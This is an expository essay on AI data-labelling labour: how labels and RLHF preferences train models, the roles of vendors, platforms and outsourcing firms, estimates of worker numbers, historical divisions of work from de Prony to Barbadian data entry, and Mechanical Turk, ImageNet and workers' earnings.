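# Who labels the data and who designs the systems: global platforms and annotation labour

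## What data labelling is and who takes part in it

In data labelling, or annotation, people attach descriptions called labels to data so that a computer program can learn from it. A label may be the word "pedestrian" on part of a photograph, a note that a customer's message sounds angry, or a mark showing which of two chatbot answers is worse.

The companies that build AI systems rarely hire these people directly. They buy labels from intermediary firms, known as vendors, and much of the work is done in another country. The company ordering it may be in California and the worker in Nairobi or Manila. Writers have compared the arrangement to colonial extraction, to the ordinary outsourcing of call centres, and to a first step into skilled work for educated people in poorer countries. Which comparison fits depends a good deal on who makes which decisions as raw data is turned into a finished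 system.

Labelling is one form of AI data work, which *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) defines as the human labour of preparing and evaluating the datasets and outputs of machine learning. The definition excludes the engineers who write the software, as well as social media moderators whose decisions never feed into an AI system. The second exclusion is hard to apply, because moderators' decisions about what to remove often become training data for automatic filters, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) points out.

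### What a label does

In the simplest case, annotators label images by drawing boxes around objects. To teach a car's software to detect people, an annotator draws a tight rectangle around each person in a photograph and picks "pedestrian" from a menu. Each rectangle is stored as four numbers and a word. During training, the model guesses where the people are, and a program measures the gap between each guess and the annotator's box, then adjusts the model to reduce it. The guesses become good after many thousands of pictures. Engineers then test the model on labelled pictures that they held back from training. They treat the annotator's boxes as correct in both stages, so the model learns errors from any misplaced boxes in its training data.

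Chatbots learn differently. The first stage of their training uses raw text with no labels at all, as Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains, and human work comes in afterwards, when the company wants the model to answer well and not merely to continue a text. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. In the usual version the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

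1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of two points means that about 88 people in 100 would choose A. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and through it the annotators' preferences (and the instructions they worked under) shape answers to questions that no annotator ever saw.

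A preference alone gives too little information about answers to specialist questions, so companies have turned to written marking criteria, or rubrics. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of AI answers to legal and other professional questions, experts wrote a list of statements for each question that are either true or false of an answer, and gave each statement a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. For example, if one criterion adds nine points for stating the right deadline for an appeal and another subtracts eight for telling the client to ignore a court order, an answer that does both earns one point. *LexRubric* (2026), a similar test for law alone, also adds up the points of every criterion that an answer meets, and three legal experts worked on each item in turn.

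Such criteria are slow to write. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, cites about three hours of expert time for each item in one benchmark. Once the criteria exist, another AI model can use them to mark answers repeatedly. Unlike the person drawing boxes, the lawyer writes some of the categories, though *PRBench* limited this freedom by fixing the scale of weights and requiring each criterion to test a single point on which most readers would agree.

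### One photograph, from order to training

Before anyone labels a picture of a busy street taken by a test car's camera, the company that orders the work (the client) writes a label scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for applying them. The client decides whether a cyclist is a separate category from a pedestrian, how large a distant figure must be to need a label, and what to do about a man half hidden by a van.

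In the car industry, "the client" is a chain of firms, and the one that orders the annotations may never see the finished car. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 specialists at a carmaker, its suppliers, research institutes and other firms in Europe, and found that tools and quality checks differed between companies. An earlier interview study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), found that the industry lacked a clear definition of annotation quality and that annotation processes were opaque. Workers and carmakers therefore both have a limited view of each other's part of the process, although the consequences for them are very different.

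The vendor agrees a price and a deadline with the client, splits the job into tasks and chooses the workers. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree and, for the technical tasks, coding experience. Of the annotators, 56% were in India, 24% in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. A vendor normally knows who the client is, but the workers often do not. Privacy International recounts a 2023 investigation by the news site The Verge, in which Kenyan annotators knew their projects only by code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

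The annotator opens the picture and draws boxes. Most are easy, but for a person standing on a scooter, the annotator has to decide whether the rules for pedestrians apply. One researcher described this doubt to Saeeda and colleagues, and an engineer at the carmaker added that nobody can write guidelines for situations that nobody has foreseen. An annotator who knew that the label would help a car decide when to brake could probably make a sensible choice. Without that knowledge, the annotator has to guess, and Saeeda and colleagues list not knowing the purpose of the labels as one of 18 recurring sources of error. Annotators commonly lack this knowledge. In consultations for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, African participants described workers who drew boxes and polygons without being told what the dataset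 was for.

A reviewer, usually another of the vendor's workers, checks the boxes against the rules and corrects them or sends them back. GIZ reports that employers often demand 98% or 99% accuracy. At 98%, an annotator who draws 200 boxes can get at most four wrong, and if the reviewer reads the scooter rule differently, that disagreement counts as one of the four. The sensible remedy would be to report the doubt to whoever wrote the rule. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that this feedback was the most striking thing missing from the process, and that teams repeated their mistakes as a result.

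The client then accepts or rejects the batch. The consequences of rejection for the annotator depend on the contract. Someone paid by the task may lose the payment for it, while an employee still receives a wage but, according to GIZ, can lose a bonus or have to work unpaid overtime after missing a target. The client's engineers combine accepted labels with others, train the model and see where it fails. They can compare the labels with the system's behaviour and change the labelling scheme for the next order. The annotator may receive the new rule some weeks later, without being told what went wrong under the old one.

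### Platforms, outsourcing firms and four decisions

Two kinds of vendor handle most of this work. A crowdwork platform offers tasks online to independent contractors, wherever they live, and usually pays by the task or the hour. An outsourcing firm, often called a BPO (for business process outsourcing), assigns the work to its own employees, commonly in an office with team leaders and quality auditors. Muldoon and colleagues, who studied one such firm in Kenya and Uganda, note that outsourcing firms tend to charge more than platforms. In return, the client gets better data security and direct contact with managers and workers, which matters when a rule is unclear.

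Some technology companies run internal platforms or keep their own small labelling teams. Since 2025, Uber has offered its drivers labelling tasks through its app, including in a trial across 12 Indian cities.

Platforms supervise workers mainly through software that allocates tasks, times them, scores the results, adjusts pay and can close accounts. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Privacy International describes how it worked on Remotasks, a platform that belonged to the vendor Scale AI. A timer ran while the annotator worked, and a task left too long went back to the common pool for someone else. New tasks appeared without warning, and one Kenyan annotator began waking every few hours at night to look for them. Former Scale AI employees said that pay varied with the number of annotators available and how urgently the client needed the work.

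Employees of outsourcing firms often have both a human supervisor and software managing their work, although Pidoux and colleagues distinguish sharply between human management in these firms and algorithmic management on platforms. GIZ, drawing on research by the labour rights group Equidem, describes cameras in the workplace and client software that measures the average time per item and flags idle minutes. These employees also work alongside colleagues and know their manager by name.

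Much of the power in either arrangement comes down to four decisions.

| Decision | On a crowdwork platform | In an outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the categories | The client, with little chance for workers to ask questions | The client, though managers can pass questions back |
| Who sets the price | The client or the platform, sometimes through software that changes the rate | Client and firm agree a contract price; the firm sets wages |
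| Who accepts the work | The client, or reviewers and software acting for it | The firm's auditors first, then the client |
| Who controls access to work | The platform, which opens accounts, allocates tasks and can suspend people | The firm, which hires people and decides whether to renew short contracts |

Annotators hold none of these outright, though the lawyer who writes marking criteria has a share in the first, and workers with rare skills may have some say over the price. Clients do not hold all four either, and some say so explicitly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies set their models' values, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that the platforms it uses "are responsible for engaging and managing data workers". These workers' tasks include choosing between model outputs, so Anthropic learns from their judgements but leaves their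 employment to the platforms.

### How many people do it

Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of data labellers. The closest available figure comes from the World Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders*, which estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The two ends of the range measure different things. For the lower one, researchers added up the registered users of online work platforms, estimated the number from web traffic where a platform published none, and divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms a worker had joined. Many of those people had stopped working or never started; the report gives 52 million active workers in one place and 60 million in another.

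The higher number comes from an online survey of 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries, of whom 956 had done online gig work. The researchers scaled up the shares by region and added an earlier estimate for North America. The result looks too high, because their full count for Vietnam and the Philippines was more than four times the figure from labour force data.

Annotators are a small part of either total. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, points out that the range includes freelancers, such as translators and web designers, as well as people who do small tasks. The World Bank reprints an older estimate that small tasks brought in about $0.1 billion of a $2 billion market in 2013. The share has presumably grown with AI. The range also misses annotators on the staff of outsourcing firms, because the survey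 question was about tasks that workers find through a website or an app.

There are narrower counts for the United States and China. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates, after adjusting for people who used several platforms, that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024 and that the industry provided a further 9,000 full-time jobs. The consultancy extrapolated from Scale AI's data to a market whose size it could place only between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion, so the total is less certain than it looks. In China, seven pilot cities employed about 140,000 people in annotation by the middle of 2026, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). This count covers only those seven cities, and the government has since announced pilots in 32 more, according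 to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

The American figure includes anyone who earned something during the year, while the Chinese one counts people in employment, so adding them gives only a rough minimum of a few hundred thousand. That total excludes India, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, all large suppliers. Pidoux and colleagues traced 17 firms across 43 African countries, but this doesn't show how many people work for them. Secrecy makes a better count difficult. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, found in 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 suppliers of data work, but it had to piece the list together from public traces. GIZ writes of millions of workers worldwide, which is plausible, but it gives no count to support this.

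## Designing and doing before the platforms, 1830s to 2005

Employers were separating those who plan a job from those who carry it out long before anyone labelled photographs for computers. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge new set of mathematical tables because the revolutionary government had divided the right angle into 100 parts, which made the old tables useless. He could not have finished in his lifetime by the usual methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk from 1824, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour and deciding to manufacture logarithms the way others manufactured pins.

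Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators turned these into the starting numbers at the top of each sheet. Seventy or eighty clerks filled in the remaining 99 lines, and they only needed to add, subtract and write legibly. A table of squares shows why these skills were enough. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 grow by 3, 5 and 7, and those steps grow by 2 each time. A clerk who knows this can add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get 25, and continue down the page without multiplying.

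De Prony's clerks did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, and these sums produced about 99% of the 2.3 million numbers. The staff calculated everything twice to catch mistakes. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the clerks he thought least intelligent. That is believable for addition, where every sum has one right answer and knowing what the table is for doesn't help a clerk, but it doesn't apply to an annotator deciding how to label a person on a scooter.

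Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who wanted to replace such clerks with a machine, argued in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) that dividing work lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step requires. In needle-making, a man who could temper needles earned up to ten shillings a day, while turning a wheel paid sixpence, a twentieth as much. If an order takes one day of tempering and nine of wheel-turning, a skilled man paid the top rate to do all of it costs 100 shillings. Hiring a sixpence-a-day worker for the wheel cuts the cost to 14 shillings and sixpence, although nobody works any faster.

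Babbage also recorded a drawback for the worker. Watchmaking had 102 branches, and an apprentice who had learned one of them could not work in another without further training.

The American writer Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, saw the division as a matter of power as well as cost. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) he argued that modern managers collected what workers knew about a job, moved the planning into an office and sent the workers instructions. He called this the separation of conception from execution. A machinist who alone knows how long a part takes to make can bargain over the pace, but loses that advantage once the planning office has timed every movement. Braverman thought the same was happening to clerks, as the journal International Socialism points out.

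Critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but he had already answered that charge in his introduction, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025). He wrote that he longed for a future age in which workers would command modern science as craftsmen had once commanded their trades. The economist Andrew Friedman raised a more damaging objection in *Industry and Labour* (1977). He argued that managers often leave skilled workers considerable discretion, because people who can use their judgement cope better with the unexpected. Braverman's account is therefore more reliable as a description of what managers can do than as a prediction of where all work is heading.

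### Factories, keyboards and software abroad

Babbage's saving grows if the employer hires the cheaper worker in a poorer country, a practice now known as labour arbitrage. For most of the colonial period and some time after it, poorer countries mainly supplied richer ones with raw materials and crops. In *The New International Division of Labour* (1980), Fröbel, Heinrichs and Kreye argued that companies had begun to reorganise manufacturing on a world scale.

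They did so partly through what Fröbel (1980), in *The Current Development of the World Economy*, calls world market factories. These plants, often in special export zones, made goods or parts to sell abroad. Companies split production into small operations and sent some of them to places where labour was cheap. Fröbel explained that wages there could stay so low because they did not have to support a worker for her whole life. Her family, often on a small farm, had raised her and would take her back when the factory had no work.

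MERIP's *A New International Division of Labor* (1981) objected that the theory relied too heavily on Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. In Latin America's major countries, over 90% of multinationals' industrial production was for the local market. Fröbel had partly recognised this, noting that Volkswagen's Mexican plant sold cars in Mexico behind import barriers as well as shipping Beetles to Europe. The objection challenges how common the theory's new factories were but does not refute the mechanism it describes. The sociologist Robin Cohen, who also criticised the theory, still credited Fröbel and his colleagues with recognising how far the movement of factories, particularly to Southeast Asia, had changed the world economy.

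Researchers already disagreed about whether a poorer country could get beyond the simple work. Fröbel called the new factories "basically parasitic" on the local economy, but he rejected the view that poor countries were stuck for good and thought some might industrialise. Much depended on who kept the design work. According to *The new logic of global production*, a text from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), research, design, finance and marketing are the most valuable parts of an international production chain, while assembly can go to separate firms anywhere in the world.

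Office work moved abroad in much the same way. By the mid-1960s cargo ships were carrying paper records to the Caribbean for typing. American Airlines set up a subsidiary, Caribbean Data Services, in Barbados in 1983–84 to process its used tickets. By the mid-1990s it employed about 1,100 people, nearly half of the island's offshore processing workforce. *Trade unions and Telework* (Bibby, 1996) gives hourly pay for data entry as $2.00 to $2.88 in Barbados, $0.80 to $1.00 in Jamaica and $7 to $8 in the United States.

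Buyers could also compare prices by the keystroke. The going rate for 10,000 keystrokes was $4 to $6 in the Philippines and a reported $65 in the United States. The American figure is hard to reconcile with American wages, because a fast typist needs only about an hour to type that many.

The anthropologist Carla Freeman did fieldwork among the Barbadian women who did this typing. Her book *High Tech and High Heels in the Global Economy* (2000) describes a floor where a hundred women entered data from an airline's ticket stubs while their computers logged their speed and accuracy. Her article *Is Local* (2001) describes Danielle, who handed out pages at a firm that typed texts for foreign publishers. Two typists entered each page, much as de Prony's clerks did each sum twice. Danielle had to track which pages still needed a second typing without keeping the typists waiting, because their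 pay depended on their speed.

Freeman asked whether such places were "electronic sweatshops" or a step into white-collar work, and found elements of both. The discipline resembled a factory's, but the women worked in air-conditioned offices, wore skirt suits and heels, and thought of themselves as professionals. The largest employer rewarded its most productive workers with vouchers for American Airlines flights, and many of the women bought clothes on trips abroad and resold them at home. Others sewed, styled hair or baked cakes for money. These second jobs helped support them, as a family farm did for Fröbel's factory worker.

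Freeman links the workers' professional identity to their lack of a union, which was unusual in a country with strong unions. Bibby also gives employer threats as a reason. When workers at one Barbadian firm tried to organise in 1984, the company threatened to move away and the workers faced dismissal.

Few of the typists learned anything that led to better work. A 1987 study by Annie Posthuma, which Bibby quotes, found that offshore offices used women only as cheap labour and gave them little valuable training. Danielle's friend Marcelle did become a manager at another firm, while Danielle left to run a bar and shop from her home.

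By 1997 even basic typing was leaving Barbados. In *Offshore data processing*, Bibby (1997) describes how the Californian company Digital Imaging moved much of this work to a centre near Beijing, where two or three people typed the same text and software compared the results. Quality control stayed in Barbados. The island's government wanted more skilled work, such as software development, and attracted a US-Indian venture, but the venture was recruiting its developers from Britain and Ireland, so the better jobs would not necessarily go to the women who had typed the tickets.

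In India, some suppliers did move from simple tasks to design, a change known as supplier upgrading. The country's early software exports were largely body shopping, in which firms sent programmers to work in clients' offices abroad. Satellite links then allowed more programmers to work from India. Bibby's 1996 report describes a programmer in Bangalore changing code on a client's computer in Bristol during the English night, so that the client found the work finished in the morning. Aneesh chose the title *Virtual Migration* (2006) because the labour crosses the border without the worker.

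Clients abroad could not supervise offices in India in person, and Aneesh argues that much of their control was built into the software. *Technologically Coded Authority*, an earlier paper of his based on interviews at some 20 firms in India and the United States, distinguishes control through an office hierarchy, through surveillance and through code. Code limits what a worker can do. If an insurance form won't accept a claim without a policy number, no supervisor has to check that the clerk has entered one. Labelling platforms later relied heavily on the same kind of control.

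Yet working inside clients' systems also taught programmers how a foreign bank or insurer ran its business. Their managers learned to estimate, document and test a project well enough to sell it at a fixed price instead of by the hour. Progress was slow. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *The Indian Software Services Industry* (2001) that most exported work was still coding, maintenance and lower-level design.

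An Indian subsidiary of the American bank Citicorp went further and developed Flexcube, a system for running banks, which it sold to other banks around the world. The subsidiary became i-flex, and in 2005 the software company Oracle agreed to buy Citigroup's 41% stake in it. Because i-flex had started inside its client, it could see the whole business, unlike a typist in Bridgetown. Indian software firms also employed engineering graduates, who could apply what they learned on one project to the next.

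Call centres offered much less of this. *Masks of Privilege* (Roy, 2023), drawing on Aneesh's later research, notes that their staff developed a "neutral accent" for talking to foreign clients. This took skill, but it didn't teach them how to design the service. Roy sees the technology sector's language of neutrality and opportunity as a cover for control.

### Collecting at the edges, classifying at the centre

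Data labelling also depends on who sets the categories, which wages and keystrokes don't show. The closest older parallel is in colonial science. In *Science in Action* (1987), the French sociologist Bruno Latour describes how the navigator Lapérouse reached the Pacific island of Sakhalin in 1787 with orders to bring back better maps. Local people drew him a map in the sand. They could let the tide wash it away because they could always draw another, but Lapérouse took a copy for Versailles, where mapmakers could compare it with charts from other voyages.

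The islanders knew their coast far better than anyone in France. France's advantage was its many records, which people could carry and compare. Latour calls places with this advantage "centres of calculation".

Botanists divided their work in a similar way, and the collectors sometimes objected. Joseph Hooker, at the botanic gardens at Kew in London, depended on unpaid collectors such as William Colenso, a missionary in New Zealand. Colenso wanted to name new species himself. The historian Jim Endersby recounts in *Imperial Nature* (2008) that Hooker told Colenso he had described some of the world's best-known ferns as new because he had no herbarium (a reference collection of dried plants).

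Hooker was right that a local variety can look like a separate species until someone sees the specimens that lie between it and its relatives. But Colenso had seen the plants alive and in different seasons, and a dried specimen preserves little of that. In data labelling, a client can compare the work of thousands of annotators, as Hooker could compare specimens, while an annotator with local knowledge like Colenso's may recognise a vehicle that the label scheme leaves out.

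Latour's account can make the centre look more self-sufficient than it was. Kapil Raj, in *Relocating Modern Science* (2007), shows that South Asians and Europeans made a good deal of scientific knowledge together in India, including maps and legal texts. So people far from the centre did some of the interpreting as well as the collecting, even if European institutions took most of the credit.

### Five questions for any division of work

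These arrangements can be compared with one another and with data labelling by asking five questions: who employs the workers, who owns the workplace, who sets the price, who sees the whole product, and whether the supplier can learn to design. Where there is no outside supplier, the last question is whether the workers can learn to design.

| Arrangement | Who employs? | Who owns the workplace? | Who sets the price? | Who sees the whole product? | Can the supplier learn to design? |
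|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Prony's tables | The state | The state | The state, as employer | The mathematicians | Hardly; the clerks needed no theory |
| Braverman's factory or office | The company | The company | The company, sometimes with a union | The planning office | Not if managers keep all the planning |
| World market factory | A multinational or its contractor | Usually the employer | The buyer presses on the product price; the employer sets wages | The multinational | Sometimes, as in South Korea and Taiwan |
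| Barbadian data entry | A foreign subsidiary or local firm | The employer | Client and firm agree a price; the firm sets wages | The client | Rarely |
| Indian software | An Indian firm, joint venture or subsidiary | The employer, or the client for staff sent abroad | Client and firm, by the hour or project | The client, and sometimes the supplier | Yes, in some firms |
| Indian call centre | An outsourcing firm or subsidiary | The employer | Client and firm agree a price; the firm sets wages | The client | Little |
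| Colonial collecting | Often nobody | Collectors work in the field; the centre owns the reference collection | Often no price; collectors receive books or recognition | The centre | Yes, but the centre may reject the result |

In most of the paid work, the employer provided the workplace and so had to pay for desks and machines even when orders were short. But Bibby found that by 1997 at least one Barbadian firm, CAST Information Processing, had begun giving work to subcontractors at home as well as to staff in its Bridgetown office. CAST typed CVs for clients of American employment agencies.

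## Mechanical Turk and labelling bought by the task, 2005 to 2020

In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and universities posted small jobs at prices they chose. People with an account did the jobs on their own computers for as long as the jobs lasted. This took home working further than the Barbadian firm that subcontracted its typing, because there was no typing firm or office.

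Amazon named Mechanical Turk after a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. The machine looked like a wooden man in a turban behind a cabinet of gears, and it beat most of its opponents because a human chess master was hiding inside. Amazon made the trick a selling point. Its launch tagline for the service was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. A customer's software could seem to recognise a face in a photograph when a person had done it.

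### Ordering people through software

Amazon Mechanical Turk advertised "Human intelligence through an API". An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands through which one program uses another. A programmer who wanted to know which of 10,000 photographs contained a dog could write a short script to send out the pictures with a question and collect the answers. The programmer didn't have to interview anyone or negotiate contracts, and the process looked much like any other request to a remote computer.

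Amazon called the customer a requester and each job a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. The requester wrote the instructions, set the reward and decided how long a worker could hold the task before the site offered it to another worker. As of April 2019, Amazon took a commission of at least 20%, according to the Wikipedia article *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, so a five-cent task cost the requester at least six cents.

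Requesters could also filter workers by what the site called qualifications, such as living in a certain country or having had more than 95% of past tasks approved. Amazon awarded the Masters qualification by running statistical models on workers' records, and according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, workers could not apply for it. The site blocked unqualified workers from accepting a task, which was the control through code that Aneesh had described in Indian software offices.

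After a worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve it and release the payment, or reject it and pay nothing. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but Amazon said that it was not a party to these transactions or responsible for settling disputes. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester through a form that passed on the worker's name and email address, but had no further appeal if the requester didn't answer.

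The agreement also gave the requester ownership of the answer as soon as the worker had done the task, even if the requester then refused to pay for it. Because the agreement made every worker an independent contractor, requesters did not have to pay the minimum wage, and workers had no claim to sick leave or to compensation for an injury.

Rejections also limited the tasks a worker could accept later. A worker with five rejections in the first 100 tasks had an approval rate of exactly 95%, and so could no longer accept tasks from requesters who required a higher rate.

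Amazon paid workers differently depending on where they lived. Workers in the United States could have their earnings sent to a bank account, while most workers elsewhere received credit for Amazon's own shop. As late as January 2021, Wikipedia's article on Mechanical Turk named India as the only exception. Workers paid in credit could not use it for rent, even though they did the same tasks at the same price. For a worker in Kenya or Venezuela, the credit was worth its face value only if Amazon sold something they wanted and would deliver it. Amazon later offered "eligible" international workers a transfer to a US bank account, and a payment company could then send them the money in local currency.

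*The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, from the Data Workers' Inquiry, draws on seven interviews from April and May 2024 with people whom Amazon was paying, or had paid, in gift cards. They lived in Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya, and wanted to choose between gift cards and bank transfers. Seven interviews are too few to show how common the complaint was, but it had been around for some time. A worker who signs as K. reported the same wish for bank accounts instead of gift cards in *What I Have Learned From International Turkers*.

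### Labelling ImageNet

The best-known dataset to come out of Mechanical Turk is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Kai Li started at Princeton in 2007. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The team typed each category's name and synonyms into search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the resulting pictures. In the average mammal category, only 26% of the pictures showed the right animal. The share was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

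People had to sort out the rest. Fei-Fei Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, showed how long this would take with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people to check every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years

One person working without sleep would have needed 19 years to label the dataset. Li and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that the team first thought of using undergraduates, and then of letting software do part of the sorting. They gave up the second idea because a dataset sorted by software can only be as good as the software, and they wanted to train something better. In the summer of 2008 they found Mechanical Turk, which let Li divide the same work among many people at once. A thousand people working at the same pace, also without sleep, would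 need about a week.

Each worker saw a category and some candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. As in de Prony's workshop, more than one person did the same work as a check on quality. But these workers also needed to know the definition, because WordNet sometimes gives a word an unusual meaning. One of its definitions of "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for hanging up keys. Some workers didn't read the definitions, so the team added links to Wikipedia and Google and then a short quiz. Workers could also give feedback, for instance that a category was impossible to picture, but otherwise they had little influence on the label scheme.

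ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008 and 3 million by December. In the project's first paper, Deng (2009) reported 3.2 million in 5,247 categories. The total reached 11 million in April 2010, and Li (2013) gave a total of more than 14 million in 22,000 categories. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries. In a 2015 talk transcribed by Digitalcast, Li said these workers had sorted nearly a billion candidate pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the original plan, which came to 400 million for almost twice as many categories.

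From 2010, research groups competed every year to write the program that best classified ImageNet's pictures. The usual measure was the share of pictures for which none of a program's five best guesses was right. This share fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. The success of a neural network in the 2012 contest led much of the field to turn to neural networks.

The contest soon needed more detailed labels. To test whether programs could find every object in a picture, the organisers had to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 images. Asking about each kind separately would have taken 80 million yes-or-no answers. The organisers avoided a good part of this work by arranging the questions so that general ones came first. If a picture contained no animal, nobody had to look for a cat, a dog or a horse.

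Li raised the question of fairness herself, in a 2010 slide that read "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She followed it with data on who the workers were, on which she marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income, and a slide on the American economy in 2008 and 2009, when the project hired more than 25,000 workers. Her point seems to have been that these were ordinary people who could use the money in a recession. That may well be true, but a worker's income doesn't show how much the labelling paid per hour. In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng thanked 34 people by name and then the 49,000 workers on one line.

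### What an hour of tasks paid

The price on a task says little about hourly pay, because a worker also spends time that nobody pays for. Suppose someone does 40 tasks at $0.05 each in 30 minutes. That is $2.00 for half an hour, an apparent rate of $4.00 an hour. But finding the tasks took another 20 minutes, and the requester rejects 10% of them. The worker gets $1.80 for 50 minutes:

$1.80 ÷ (50/60) = $2.16 an hour

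This is the effective hourly pay. Search time lowers it more than rejections do. The worker would have made $2.40 an hour if only the rejections were removed, and $3.60 if only the search time were removed.

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) has the largest set of recorded earnings. The data came from a browser plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install, and covered 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The plugin logged when a worker accepted a task, when they submitted it or returned it unfinished, and what it paid. The median worker made about $2 an hour. Only 4% made more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

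The exact figure depends on what counts as working time. Workers often accepted several tasks at once so nobody else could take them, then did them one after another. Timing each task from acceptance to submission counts some minutes more than once. Hara and colleagues therefore also tried counting overlapping minutes only once, and then adding gaps of less than a minute between tasks.

| What counts as working time | Median per worker | Median per task or run of tasks |
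|---|---|---|
| Every task, from acceptance to submission or return | $1.77 | $2.54 |
| The same, with overlapping minutes counted once | $2.11 | $3.18 |
| The same, plus gaps of under a minute | $1.99 | $1.77 |

In their introduction, Hara and colleagues write that median pay rises to $3.18 if one ignores unpaid work. They are comparing a figure from the right-hand column with the median worker's $1.77, which comes from a column that measures something different. Comparisons within the right-hand column are also distorted, because adding the short gaps merges 2.56 million entries into 635,000, so that a long session counts no more than a single task. The middle column is a fairer guide, and there the gaps lower the median by 12 cents, or about 6%.

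That is far less than in the worked example, partly because of the one-minute limit. Someone who searched for work for ten minutes at a stretch appears in the data as having taken a break. If the worker in the example searched like this, the method would put the pay at $4.00 an hour, since it also treats submitted tasks as paid. The study probably understates how much searching lowers hourly pay, perhaps by a lot.

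Another feature of the method has the opposite effect, because it may overstate the time workers lost on unfinished tasks. Workers returned 13% of the tasks they had accepted, and these tasks made up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the simple count. Hara and colleagues conclude that unfinished tasks cost workers more than searching or rejection did. But half of those tasks lasted under 30 seconds, while the average was over six minutes, which suggests that a few sat open for hours. The researchers removed the longest 5% of submitted tasks from the data but did not trim the returned ones. When they counted overlapping minutes only once, the total fell to 98,427 hours. Workers may have spent many of the hours that seem lost on unfinished tasks doing other paid work.

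Rejection was rarer than in the example. Requesters had rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome was known, which were about 30% of all tasks. Workers may have kept that rate low by returning tasks they were unsure of, since a returned task did not count against them. More than a third of the tasks in the data required a minimum approval rate, so a worker could reasonably give up a few minutes' pay to protect theirs.

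Pay also varied widely between tasks. The median was $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but the typical worker made $2 because a small number of requesters posted most of the low-paid work. One of them accounted for 405,709 tasks in the data, while 3,667 requesters posted a single task each.

The workers had all chosen to install the plugin, and Hara and colleagues didn't know where they lived. An American on $2 an hour earned less than a third of the legal minimum for an employee. The same $2 bought much more in India, though a worker there might have had less choice in how they were paid. The figures cover one platform in the mid-2010s and don't show what annotators earn now.

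### Why so many buyers still paid so little

A buyer has monopsony power when it can pay less than work is worth because workers cannot easily go elsewhere. The usual example is a town with one mine. Mechanical Turk workers seem able to go elsewhere easily, since those in Hara's data had more than 20,000 requesters to choose from and could switch between them with a click. In theory, a requester that underpaid should have lost its workers within minutes.

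In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Dube, Jacobs and colleagues measured the elasticity of labour supply to a single requester, which is the percentage by which the supply of workers grows when that requester raises pay by 1%. Where competition is fierce, the elasticity is very large, because a small raise draws workers away from other requesters. They found it to be about 0.1. If 100 people accepted a task in a day at ten cents, a raise to eleven cents would have brought in one more.

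One of their two methods used listings from the site. Their program copied the available tasks every 30 minutes, and later every ten, until Amazon banned it in August 2017. Combined with an older archive, this gave them about 645,000 batches of tasks from 2014 to 2017. A better-paid batch should attract workers and fill sooner, but better-paid tasks also tend to be longer or harder, which slows them down. The economists therefore trained one model to predict the reward from the wording and other features of a listing, and another to predict how long the batch would last. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, but only slightly.

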